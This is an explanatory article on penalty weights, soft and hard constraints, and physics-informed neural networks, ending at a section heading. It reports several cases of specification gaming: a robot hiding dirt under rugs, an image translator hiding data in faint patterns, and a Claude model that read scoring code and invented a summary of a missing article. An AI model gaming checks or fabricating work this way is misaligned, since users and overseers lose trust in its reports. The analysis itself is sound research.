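# Weighted Soft Constraints and Specification Gaming in Trained Forecasting and Learning Systems

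## Losses, penalties, constraints and rewards

In machine learning, a designer picks a number that measures how well a model is doing, and a training procedure adjusts the model to optimise that number. Usually the designer wants several things at once. For example, a river model should predict tomorrow's flow without creating water from nothing, and a language model should answer correctly without running on for pages. The easiest way to get both is to add the second requirement to the number as a penalty multiplied by a weight. The requirement is then a soft constraint, which training can trade against the other terms in the sum. Sometimes this trade produces a system that has an excellent score but is worse at its job. Researchers use the term specification gaming when a system scores well on the stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose.

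### A forecast and its penalty

A training loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on its training data, so lower is better. The usual loss for forecasts is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the forecasts and the true values. The primary target is what the designer wants the system to do well, which here is to forecast accurately.

Suppose the true temperatures at four successive hours are 10, 14, 18 and 14 degrees. The designer has noisy thermometers, believes that real temperatures do not jump about, and therefore adds a penalty term, the mean squared change from one hour to the next. A penalty weight sets how much this term counts:

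total loss = squared error + weight × penalty

| | Hourly values | Squared error | Penalty | Total at weight 0.1 | Total at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10, 14, 18, 14 | 0 | 16 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Forecast A | 11, 14, 17, 14 | 0.5 | 9 | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| Forecast B | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Forecast A misses two of the hours by one degree. Forecast B repeats the average temperature four times, so it doesn't show when the day will be warm. Yet A's total loss is 0.5 plus 9 times the weight, while B's stays at 8, so B has the lower loss once the weight exceeds 7.5/9, or about 0.83. A perfect forecast has a higher loss than A above a weight of about 0.07 and a higher loss than B above 0.5. At weight 1, its loss is twice B's.

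A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Real training changes them in small steps by gradient descent, rather than choosing between two finished forecasts. Each step computes how steeply the loss rises or falls with each parameter, then moves each one a little way downhill. In the toy forecast, a single parameter, the swing *s*, stretches or flattens the curve around 14 degrees. The truth has *s* = 1, forecast A has *s* = 0.75 and forecast B has *s* = 0. The squared error is 8(1 − *s*)² and the penalty is 16*s*². At forecast A with no penalty, the slope of the loss is −4, so a step of 0.01 times the slope moves *s* up to 0.79, towards the truth. With a penalty weight of 1, the slope is +20, and the same rule moves *s* down to 0.55. Training settles at *s* = 1/(1 + 2 × weight), which is one third at weight 1 and approaches the flat line only as the weight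 grows very large.

### Soft constraints, hard constraints and what a low penalty leaves open

A strict constraint cannot be traded off against the objective. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, write the constrained problem as minimising an objective *f*(*x*) subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ ε, where *g* is the constrained quantity and ε is the constraint level, a threshold in the same units as *g*. A solution that exceeds the threshold is inadmissible, however low its *f*(*x*). The penalised problem instead minimises *f*(*x*) + *c* × *g*(*x*), where *c* is the penalty weight, and does not include ε. A designer who will not accept an hourly change above 5 degrees can set ε to 5 in the constrained problem. In the penalised problem the designer can set only *c*, and the level reached in training depends on that weight.

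Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be the better choice when the quantity is a preference or one aim among several. They object to using penalties for requirements that nobody meant to trade off. For example, a language model that must give no unsafe responses may end up giving a few in return for being slightly more helpful.

A hard constraint holds for every output the model can produce, usually because of how the designer built the model. A rainfall model that passes its last number through an exponential function cannot forecast negative rain, whatever its parameters. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) lists more general methods, including projecting each output onto the nearest permitted one and putting a small optimisation problem inside the network as a layer. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed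 neural networks*, compares two versions of a fluid-flow solver, where an identity ties the vorticity (the local spin of the fluid) to another field, the stream function. One version outputs both fields and is penalised when they violate the identity. The other outputs only the stream function and computes the vorticity from it, so the identity always holds. By contrast, even a well-balanced penalty tends to produce a compromise that does not meet the condition to machine precision, as *Fundamentals of Regression* (2025) notes.

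There are therefore three separate things to check: whether the measured penalty is small, whether the constraint behind it holds, and whether the system serves its primary target. The temperature example shows that a system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose the constraint is a limit of 5 degrees per hour. Forecast B has a penalty of zero and keeps the limit, but it is a poor forecast. A 24-hour forecast that stays at 14 degrees all morning, jumps to 24 at noon and stays there breaks the limit, which forecast A easily keeps. Yet its penalty is only 100/23, about 4.3, less than half of A's, because the single change of 10 degrees is averaged over 23 hourly changes. The true temperatures never change by more than 4 degrees in an hour, so they keep the limit, but they have the highest penalty of all.

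Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint satisfied on the training data may not hold on new data. This applies to the constrained methods they prefer as much as to penalties.

### Physical laws as penalties

Many physical laws are differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rates of change. The standard small example is a weight on a spring, whose acceleration is proportional to its displacement and in the opposite direction. Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021), in *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, write this as *m* × acceleration = −*k* × displacement, set both *m* and *k* to 1.5, and release the weight from rest at position −2. The correct motion is a steady oscillation between −2 and 2.

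The residual is the amount by which a proposed motion fails to satisfy the equation, in this case 1.5 × acceleration + 1.5 × displacement. A motion that stays at −2 forever meets both starting conditions, but its residual is −3 at every moment. A motion that stays at 0 forever has a residual of zero, because a weight hanging at rest obeys the law of springs, but it does not start at −2. A differential equation normally has many solutions, and the starting values and the values at the edges of the region determine which one applies.

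A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, turns all of this into one loss. The network takes a time (or a point in space and time) as its input and returns the physical quantity there, and software computes its derivatives exactly. The general loss has four kinds of term:

total loss = *w*₁ × data error + *w*₂ × equation residual + *w*₃ × boundary error + *w*₄ × initial error

Each term is a mean of squares over its own set of points. Training computes the equation residual at the collocation points. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion*, distinguish forward problems from inverse problems. In a forward problem, the equation and its conditions are complete, and the data term can be absent. In an inverse problem, something is missing, such as a coefficient in the equation, and gradient descent can estimate it from observations along with the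 network's parameters. The spring is a forward problem with equal weights, where the motion stuck at −2 has a loss of 9 from the equation term and the motion stuck at 0 has a loss of 4 from the starting position.

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the weights set the network's priorities among the four terms of the loss, and the equation residual is usually much smaller numerically than the boundary and initial errors. Equal weights therefore do not give the terms equal importance. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) stresses that a small residual does not by itself imply a small error in the solution. One reason is that the equation term measures the residual only at the collocation points.

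### Policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward instead of having its outputs compared with correct answers. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation, to increase the total reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that gets positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative reward for breaking the mug. The negative reward is a penalty term with its sign reversed, since designers subtract a penalty from a reward but add it to a loss. The penalty's weight has the same role in both cases.

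The reward a designer can compute, called the proxy reward, seldom exactly matches the one the designer has in mind, called the true reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small example in which a robot moves about a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells not showing dirt, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that always covers dirt averaged a sensor score of 24.0 with no deliveries, while the policy that carries dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries, so the proxy reward did not favour removing the dirt over hiding it.

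Osei trained a network on the sensor reward, with some added guidance towards dirt and bin, and it delivered nothing. Osei then subtracted two points for each rug, and two more if the robot was still holding dirt when time ran out. A rug gains one point from the sensor, so covering now loses a point overall. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. This change cannot be attributed to the penalty alone, because the retrained robot also had demonstrations of honest cleaning in half of every training batch and 800 practice episodes instead of 500.

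### Specification gaming and its neighbours

The standard definition of specification gaming, from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues' *Specification gaming* (2020), is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a simulated arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to flip the block over. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) splits the definition into two conditions: the developers or users must not have intended the action, and it must score highly on the evaluation function.

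Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" as a synonym for specification gaming, while others reserve it for what happens during training. The narrower sense is more useful, in which reward hacking is specification gaming in reinforcement learning, where the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gives a formal definition. Specification gaming can also occur without a reward. Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN, an image translator whose loss included a term penalising visible changes when an aerial photograph was turned into a map and back. An ordinary map does not have room for that much detail, so the network met this requirement by hiding the photograph's details in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see. Black dots on a white roof reappeared intact in the reconstructed photograph,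 although that part of the map looked plain grey.

A disappointing result can also have other causes, which need different remedies. One is an intended trade-off, which the designer would still endorse after seeing the outcome. If the designer wants a smooth temperature curve for a wall display and is willing to give up half a degree of accuracy for it, forecast A is fine. Whether a trade-off was intended depends on what the designer wanted, so no calculation can settle it.

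A model overfits when it matches chance patterns in its training data, so its error is low on that data and high on new data. More training examples help reduce overfitting, as the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng points out in his lecture slides, but they do not correct a wrong objective. A model that games its objective can keep scoring well on new data because the objective measures the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises developers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward.

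Optimisation has failed when the objective ranks the good answer first but training does not find it. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) gives a simple test for this, which is to compute the objective for both the system's output and an answer known to be better. In Ng's example, a learning algorithm lands a helicopter more roughly than a human pilot does. If the reward function scores the pilot's landing higher, the search is at fault. If it scores the pilot's landing the same or lower, the reward function needs to be fixed.

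The test works on forecast B. At a weight of 0.5, forecast A has a total loss of 5 and B has 8, so a training run that returned B would be an optimisation failure. At a weight of 1, the totals are 9.5 and 8. The worse forecast now has the lower loss, so a better optimiser would not recover the lost accuracy. Overfitting cannot explain the result either, because B has a large error on the training data. Smoothness penalties are used partly to prevent overfitting, and at this weight the penalty is too strong.

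The remaining term, specification gaming, applies to forecast B if the designer wanted accurate temperatures, but the case is mild. The weight is too large, but there is no loophole like covering dirt with a rug. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the term misweighting for an objective that contains the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. This is the closest label for forecast B, though it does not fit perfectly, because the true temperatures have a penalty of 16 and a designer who cared only about accuracy would not want the penalty at zero under any weight. Reward hacking does not fit because no policy is collecting rewards.

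The word "gaming" wrongly suggests cheating. Nothing in the temperature example could cheat, since gradient descent just computed a slope of +20 and moved a number from 0.75 to 0.55. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about agents that learned to play the dungeon game NetHack for its score. Many of them stayed on the early levels killing monsters and ignored the game's main quest, and they did not know that this was undesirable. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this kind of behaviour to the misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a weaker algorithm might miss the loophole and land closer to what the designer meant, so better optimisation makes a careless objective more harmful.

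The question of intention is harder to dismiss for language models that reason in text. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model since superseded, had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. It opened the file containing the scoring code, found that the code checked only the format, and invented a summary. Perhaps "intended" is the right word for that, but the behaviour meets both tests in the definition either way, because nobody wanted an invented summary and it scored well.

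## What a penalty weight controls

In the temperature example, training settles at a swing of *s* = 1/(1 + 2 × weight), so each weight leads to a definite penalty, 16*s*², and a definite squared error, 8(1 − *s*)²:

| Weight | Swing | Penalty reached | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.78 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 5.12 |

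In each row, no other swing gives a lower squared error at the same penalty. If we plot the penalty on the horizontal axis and the squared error on the vertical axis, the five points therefore lie on the trade-off curve, or Pareto front, which shows the lowest attainable error for each penalty. The designer chooses a point on this curve only indirectly, by setting the weight. The weight fixes a slope, and training finds the point where the curve has that slope.

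### Sliding a line against the trade-off curve

Each possible model is a point on the graph, with the penalised quantity *g* on the horizontal axis and the objective *f* on the vertical axis. For a given weight *c*, all points with the same total, *f* + *cg*, lie on a straight line with slope −*c*, because each extra unit of *g* adds *c* to the total and *f* must fall by *c* to offset it. Lines with lower totals lie further down and to the left. As a line with this slope slides down, the last attainable point it touches is the model with the lowest total.

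If the curve is smooth and convex, meaning that it sags like a hanging chain, the line touches it as a tangent and the two slopes are equal. The calculus is short. Let *F*(*g*) be the height of the curve at *g*, so that the total is *F*(*g*) + *cg*. At its lowest point the derivative is zero, so *F*′(*g*) + *c* = 0 and therefore

*c* = −*F*′(*g*)

Convexity guarantees that this point is a minimum. If the lowest total is at an end of the curve, the slopes need not match. In the temperature example, *F*(*g*) = 8(1 − √*g*/4)², and minus its slope is 2/√*g* − 1/2. At a penalty of 9, this equals 1/6, the weight that produces forecast A in the table.

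The weight is therefore an exchange rate between squared error and the penalty. At forecast A, a further small cut in the penalty raises squared error by one sixth as much, and training at a weight of 1/6 stops there because the next cut would raise it by a larger fraction. A tax similarly sets a price on an activity, and how much of the activity remains depends on everyone's costs.

The weight sets the penalty's level only indirectly, because the level also depends on the data. Suppose the designer wants hourly changes of no more than 2 degrees, which in this example means a penalty of 4. The right weight is 0.5, but the designer would need to know the curve's slope at that point to choose it. In a week when the temperatures swing twice as far, through 6, 14, 22 and 14 degrees, the same weight still halves the swing, so the forecast changes by 4 degrees an hour and its penalty is 16, four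 times the intended level.

In the constrained problem, the same slope is called a Lagrange multiplier. It is the rate at which the best objective value improves when a constraint is slightly relaxed, so a designer who required the penalty to be at most 9 would find a multiplier of 1/6. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in a convex problem, the constrained optimum is among the minimisers of the penalised objective when the penalty's weight equals the multiplier. They add that the correct weight is rarely known in advance and that deep learning problems are rarely convex.

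### A curve that no weight can follow

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong without convexity, using an example adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to minimise cos *x* while keeping sin *x* at or below ε, with *x* between 0 and π/2. As *x* increases over this range, cos *x* falls and sin *x* rises, so the best allowed *x* is the largest one, where sin *x* = ε. For ε = 0.6, that is *x* ≈ 0.64, where cos *x* = 0.8.

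The penalised version minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, which is 1 at *x* = 0 and *c* at *x* = π/2. Its second derivative, −cos *x* − *c* sin *x*, is negative between these points, so the function is concave and its minimum is at one of the two ends. If *c* is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. If *c* is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is well inside the limit but the cosine has its worst possible value. If *c* is 1, the two ends tie. A weight of 0.99 therefore gives the same answer as no penalty, while a weight of 1.01 gives the same answer as minimising the penalty alone.

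Setting the weight to the Lagrange multiplier doesn't help. For ε = 0.6 the multiplier is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. With that weight, the slope of the total is zero at the point the designer wants, *x* ≈ 0.64, but that point is the maximum. The total there is 1.25, compared with 1 at one end and 0.75 at the other.

On the graph of *f* against *g*, this trade-off curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. A straight line sliding down towards the origin always last touches it at one of its two ends. Most curves have some stretches that sag towards the origin and others that bulge away from it. If a string is pulled tight underneath such a curve, then for each point the string touches, some weight selects that point. Where the string runs straight beneath a bulge, the two ends of the bulge tie at one weight, and any other weight selects a point at one of those ends or beyond, so no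 weight selects a point between them.

Suppose, for example, that training could produce three versions of a language model:

- one that answers in 100 words on average and makes 10 mistakes per hundred questions
- one that uses 150 words and makes 6 mistakes
- one that uses 200 words and makes none

With a penalty of *c* per word, the 150-word version beats the shortest one only if *c* is below 0.08 and beats the longest one only if *c* is above 0.12, so no value of *c* makes it the best. But a designer with a limit of 160 words needs this version, and a constrained search would return it.

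It is hard to know in advance whether a given problem has this difficulty. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for a bulge at the required level means knowing the curve around it, and anyone who knows that has already solved the constrained problem. Their example proves that the failure can happen but doesn't show how often it happens in large networks.

### The trade-off curve of a physics-informed network

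Physics-informed neural networks are unusual because, in principle, they need no trade-off between fitting the data and satisfying the equation. If the equation and the measurements are both correct, the true solution has zero data error and zero residual, so the trade-off curve is a single point. According to *How to Select Physics-Informed Neural Networks in the Absence of Ground Truth*, this ideal is not typical, and training with different weights produces models with different compromises. Noisy data, a small network or incomplete training can each keep the losses above zero. Researchers can therefore plot only an apparent trade-off curve, made up of the losses that training reaches.

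*Data vs. Physics* (Rohrhofer, 2021) is an early study of these curves. It varied the balance between the data error and the equation residual for the diffusion equation, which describes how heat or dye spreads, and the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The shape of the curves depended heavily on the parameters of the physical system, such as its size and its diffusivity (how fast the heat or dye spreads).

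The diffusion equation shows why. It sets the rate of change in time equal to the diffusivity times the curvature in space. If a slightly wrong solution for a metal rod is squeezed onto a rod half as long, the curvature is four times as large and everything happens four times as fast, so the residual is four times as large and its square 16 times. The error in the temperatures is unchanged. The trade-off curve therefore stretches 16-fold along the physics axis and its slope at each matching point becomes 16 times gentler, so the weight on the physics term must fall to one sixteenth to give the same compromise. Doubling the diffusivity instead makes the squared residual four times as large, so the weight must fall to a quarter. Keeping the old weight would unintentionally change the balance between data and physics. Rohrhofer also tested methods that adapt the weights during training.

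The curve compares training losses, but the designer usually cares about something else, such as a forecast. Linka, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Physics-Informed Neural Networks for real-world nonlinear dynamical systems*, worked with the number of new COVID-19 cases reported worldwide on each day of 2021, a year with three pronounced waves. They trained networks on the first 225 days and compared the forecasts with the other 140. Their penalty term was the residual of a damped spring, whose oscillations gradually die away, and training estimated the spring's stiffness, damping and resting level from the data. The loss gave the physics a share ε and the data a share 1 − ε, so ε/(1 − ε) corresponds to the weight *c*. (This ε is a weight, unlike the constraint level above.)

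With no physics at all, the network matched the training data well and then forecast a flat line, because cases were on a plateau on day 225. As ε rose from 0.000001 to 0.01, the fit to the training data got worse and the forecast got better. At ε = 1, with no data in the loss, the result was a spring at rest, with no waves. Linka and colleagues estimate that the best share is about 0.001, far below an equal weighting of data and physics. However, they chose it by adding the training and forecast errors, and a forecaster in August 2021 could not have known the forecast errors. The estimate also comes from one year of one disease, so it has little use elsewhere. The more informative result is that a worse fit to the training data can be worth accepting for better performance on the primary target.

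*How to Select Physics-Informed Neural Networks in the Absence of Ground Truth* suggests using the shape of the trade-off curve between the two losses when there is no later data to check against. Its method trains models at many weights, plots one loss against the other, and finds the point where the curve bulges most towards the origin. Moving away from that point in either direction reduces one loss slightly but increases the other a lot. The method then scores all the models again with the weight found at that point, so that their totals are comparable even though they were trained under different weights.

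### Units, scale and several penalties at once

A weight also depends on units. If the designer of the temperature forecast measures change per minute instead of per hour, each change is 60 times smaller and the penalty is 3,600 times smaller. The weight must rise from 0.5 to 1,800 to produce the same forecast. The terms of a physics-informed loss also differ in scale. *Inverse Dirichlet weighting enables reliable training of physics informed neural networks* (Maddu, 2022) describes such imbalances as a cause of failed training.

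One remedy is to estimate the size of each term beforehand and choose weights that cancel the differences. Chou, Liu and Lin (2025), in *Impact of Loss Weight and Model Complexity on Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tried this on three standard problems in fluid dynamics and heat transfer. They computed derivatives from the differences between neighbouring points on a grid with spacing *h*. For heat conduction in a square plate, calculating the residual involves dividing by *h*², so the squared residual should be about 1/*h*⁴ times the boundary error. On their finest grid, with *h* = 1/50, that factor is 6.25 million.

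They compared three schemes: equal weights, fully balanced weights that cancel the whole factor, and square-root weights that cancel only its square root. These are the mean squared errors on the finest grid, in thousandths, measured against a conventional numerical solution:

| Problem | Equal weights | Fully balanced | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat conduction in a plate | 3.76 | 3.44 | 0.19 |
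| Heat carried by a flow while it spreads | 218 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Fluid in a box with a sliding lid | 2.47 | 11.1 | 2.09 |

The second row is for the weaker of the two flows tested. Full balancing cut the error almost 190-fold in the second problem but more than quadrupled it in the third. A likely reason is that the estimate includes the division by *h*² but ignores the size of the differences being divided. In a smooth solution those differences shrink as the grid gets finer, so the residual grows much less than the formula would give and full balancing overcorrects. Chou and colleagues give a similar reason for taking the square root, but they call that scheme exploratory and do not claim it is optimal.

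The square-root weights beat equal weights in all 12 tabulated combinations of problem, flow and grid. Some of the margins are tiny, such as 0.553 against 0.567 for the box on the middle grid. The table gives one error per combination and no spread across repeated runs, so differences that small may be chance. Even a perfect estimate of scale would only keep one term from dominating another, without determining the slope at which the designer would want to stop.

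Fixed weights can still work very well when someone chooses them for the specific problem. Strelow, Gerisch and colleagues (2023) compared many variants of physics-informed networks, including algorithms that balance the loss terms automatically, on gas transport. The original method with specifically chosen constant weights gave the best results in their tests.

Weights are harder to choose when there are several penalties, because changing one weight alters the effect of the others. Suppose the temperature designer adds a second penalty, the mean squared distance from the usual 14 degrees. The best swing is now 1/(1 + 2 × first weight + second weight). With a first weight of 0.5 and no second penalty, the swing is 0.5 and the smoothness penalty is 4. If the designer gives the second penalty a weight of 1, the swing falls to one third and the smoothness penalty to 1.78, although the smoothness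 weight is still 0.5. The loss for Chou and colleagues' box of fluid has five terms: two for momentum, one for the conservation of mass and two for conditions at the walls. Only the ratios between the weights affect which solution is best, so the designer has four numbers to choose. Trying every combination of ten values for each would take 10,000 training runs.

A penalty weight rarely transfers from one task to another because it depends on the units, the scale of the data, the other penalties and the slope of a trade-off curve that changes with the model. A constraint level such as "at most 5 degrees per hour" means the same thing for any model and any week.

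### Seven training runs for one number

Ramirez and colleagues measured how much work it takes to find a weight in a small experiment, which repeats one from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The task was to train a network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most half of its connections. Engineers call the share of connections in use the density, and a low density saves memory and computing time. The penalty was the density multiplied by a weight. The search began with two extreme weights and repeatedly tried the midpoint of the remaining range, on a logarithmic scale, until the density was within one percentage point of 50%.

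| Run | Weight | Density | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The weight's effect on density is far from proportional. Raising the weight more than 30-fold between runs 1 and 3 lowers the density by 16 points, while raising it less than two and a half times between runs 4 and 5 lowers the density by 15. A designer could not easily have predicted the seventh run from the first three. The accepted network is slightly over the limit and passes only because of the one-point tolerance.

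The experiment is good evidence of how much time tuning takes, but weaker evidence for Ramirez and colleagues' conclusion that too large a weight harms performance by removing capacity the network needs. The network with 25% of its connections has the same training accuracy as the one with 84.5%. Digit recognition is probably too easy to reveal a loss, and the table doesn't include accuracy on new images. Unlike the cosine example, this experiment showed no unreachable levels, since intermediate weights gave intermediate densities all the way down. The whole search took about an hour, at roughly eight minutes a run. For a model that takes weeks to train, seven runs would require a lot of time and compute, which is one reason to use multiplier methods that adjust the weight during a single run.

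### When a penalty is the right formulation

The case for a penalty is strongest where no clear threshold exists, as with many soft preferences and proxy measurements. A hard limit would then impose a more precise cutoff than the problem supports, as Ramirez and colleagues concede. The smooth temperature curve is an example if the designer has only a general belief that temperatures change gradually, because nobody can say why 4.9 degrees an hour should be acceptable and 5.1 should not.

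A penalty also makes sense when the designer knows the exchange rate between two goals. A company might pay a known amount for every word its language model produces and lose a known amount for every wrong answer. The ratio of the two amounts is the correct weight, and that weight should determine the average answer length. A word limit would be arbitrary. By contrast, a model too big for a phone's memory cannot run, however accurate it is, so no exchange rate between size and accuracy describes that problem.

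Much of the disagreement concerns cases in between, where a designer has a rough limit in mind and a penalty is easier to use. A penalty needs only one loss and the usual training software, and a few trials often give an acceptable result. Constrained training can oscillate or fail to settle, and the remedies add settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues grant all of this, but answer that the penalised version has the same difficult optimisation landscape and shifts the difficulty to finding a weight. They add that an acceptable compromise still fails to meet a non-negotiable requirement. They object to fixed weights on the constrained quantity itself, and exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the violation of a limit.

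They also argue that weights make developers less accountable, because raising a limit is a visible decision while lowering a weight looks like routine tuning. In their example, a classifier is supposed to treat two groups equally, but a slightly lower weight allows a small gap in return for accuracy, and the developers then report only the accuracy. This is a fair worry, but a team can address it by stating the level it is aiming for, and can still train with a penalty. The search for 50% density, for example, had a declared target, so anyone could check each run against it. The team still has to do the extra runs, and may be unable to reach the target if the curve bulges there.

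For physical laws, the choice between a hard and a soft constraint depends on how far the designer trusts the equation. Ramirez and colleagues count the governing equations of a physics-informed network among the requirements that must hold, which is reasonable for heat flowing through a metal plate whose properties are known. Linka and colleagues used an oscillator equation for an epidemic, but as a simple description of its three waves, not as a law that epidemics obey. A network that obeyed the equation exactly could not fit the waves where they differed from a fading oscillation. A soft constraint lets the network depart from the equation where the case counts disagree with it.

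## When a penalty guarantees a constraint

When a designer trusts a requirement completely, a penalty can still enforce it, sometimes exactly. Unlike the penalties described so far, this one must apply only to the amount by which a model breaks the limit, and its weight must be above a threshold that depends on the problem. The mathematics is classical and works well on small examples, but neural networks satisfy only some of its assumptions, and a designer can check even fewer.

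### Penalising a quantity or only its violation

Let *g*(*x*) now stand for the constrained quantity minus its limit, so that the constraint is *g*(*x*) ≤ 0. The violation is max(0, *g*(*x*)), which is the excess over the limit, or zero if there is no excess. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) defines a penalty function as a continuous function that is never negative and equals zero exactly when the constraint holds. The violation and its square both fit this definition. *g* itself does not, because it is negative whenever the constrained quantity is below its limit. If *g* were used as the penalty, training could lower the total by pushing the quantity further below the limit than the constraint requires.

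A small problem shows the difference: minimise (*x* − 2)² with *x* at most 1. Without the limit the answer would be 2, and the best permitted answer is 1. The objective's slope at 1 is −2, so the Lagrange multiplier is 2. With *g*(*x*) = *x* − 1, these are the values of *x* that minimise the objective plus each kind of penalty:

| Weight | Penalty on *g* itself | Penalty on the squared violation | Penalty on the violation |
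|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 9 | −2.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 99 | −47.5 | 1.01 | 1 |

Penalising *g* itself gives *x* = 2 − weight/2, which is right only when the weight is 2. At a weight of 4 it overshoots to *x* = 0, where the objective is 4 instead of 1. Penalising the squared violation moves *x* closer to the limit as the weight grows, but *x* never reaches it. Penalising the plain violation gives the right answer at any weight of 2 or more.

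The same change would have helped the designer of the temperature forecast, who wanted a smoothness penalty of 4. Weighting the whole penalty required a weight of exactly 0.5, and the same weight gave a penalty of 16 in a week with swings twice as large. If the designer penalises only the excess over 4, any weight above 0.5 gives exactly 4 in the first week and any weight above 1.5 does so in the second, so a weight of 2 works in both.

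Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, compared the two kinds of penalty on a network that had to recognise handwritten digits and also redraw each image with an error of at most 0.01. One version of the loss penalised the redrawing error itself at a fixed weight. The other penalised only the excess over 0.01, with a weight that grew by 1% after each of 250 passes through the data, or about 12-fold in all. These are averages over three training runs, measured on the training images:

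| Penalty on | Weight | Accuracy | Mean redrawing error | Images within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the error itself | 10 | 98.9% | 0.0179 | 17% |
| the error itself | 100 | 98.3% | 0.0086 | 69% |
| the error itself | 1,000 | 95.6% | 0.0064 | 85% |
| the excess | 10, growing | 98.4% | 0.0109 | 52% |
| the excess | 100, growing | 97.1% | 0.0082 | 78% |
| the excess | 1,000, growing | 94.6% | 0.0077 | 84% |

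When only the excess over the limit was penalized, the mean error stayed much closer to the limit across the same hundredfold range of weights. Lanzillotta and colleagues also say that this avoids needless losses of accuracy, but their table doesn't clearly show it. A weight of 1,000 on the error itself gave higher accuracy than a starting weight of 1,000 on the excess, with about as many images within the limit. The gain is clearer in the size of the remaining violations, which were on average about half as large in the last row as in the third. No setting brought every image within the limit.

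### Squared violations

The squared violation is the usual choice because it is smooth, which suits gradient descent. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, proves the standard result about it for constraints of the form *h*(*x*) = 0. The result also covers limits if *h* is the violation. The theorem assumes that the objective *f* and the violation are continuous, that *f* never falls below some number *f*min, that the constrained problem has a best solution *x*\*, and that the optimiser finds a global minimum *x*ₘ of the total for each weight *m*. Any point that these solutions approach as *m* goes to infinity is a global solution of the constrained problem.

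The proof compares two totals. The total at *x*ₘ cannot be higher than the total at *x*\*, where the penalty is zero, so

*f*(*x*ₘ) + *m* × violation² ≤ *f*(*x*\*)

The squared violation is therefore at most (*f*(*x*\*) − *f*min)/*m*, which shrinks to zero as *m* grows. By the same inequality, *f*(*x*ₘ) is never above *f*(*x*\*), so a point reached in the limit is permitted and at least as good as the best permitted solution. In the small problem, *f*(*x*\*) is 1 and *f*min is 0, so a weight of 99 guarantees a violation of at most about 0.1. The actual violation is 1/(1 + *m*), or 0.01.

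A squared penalty with a finite weight *m* generally leaves some violation because its slope is almost zero near the limit. At *x* = 1 the objective falls with a slope of −2 while the squared penalty has a slope of 0, so going slightly over the limit always lowers the total. The slopes balance when 2*m* × violation equals 2 × (1 − violation), which gives a violation of 1/(1 + *m*). No violation remains if the objective has no reason to cross the limit, such as when *x* must be at most 3. Lanzillotta and colleagues saw the same effect in their networks, where squared penalties tended to leave tiny violations on every image, while penalizing the plain violation reduced it to exactly zero on many of them. They therefore used the plain violation in their main experiments, although their convergence proof covers the squared one.

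The equation term of a physics-informed network is a mean of squared residuals, so this result applies to it. If noisy measurements pull the network away from the equation, a finite weight generally leaves some residual even after perfect training.

A designer can compensate by setting a slightly stricter limit than necessary. With the limit tightened from 1 to 0.9 and a weight of 10, the solution under the squared penalty is exactly 1. But choosing the right margin requires knowing the objective's slope, just as choosing the right weight on *g* does.

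### Absolute violations and a proof of exactness

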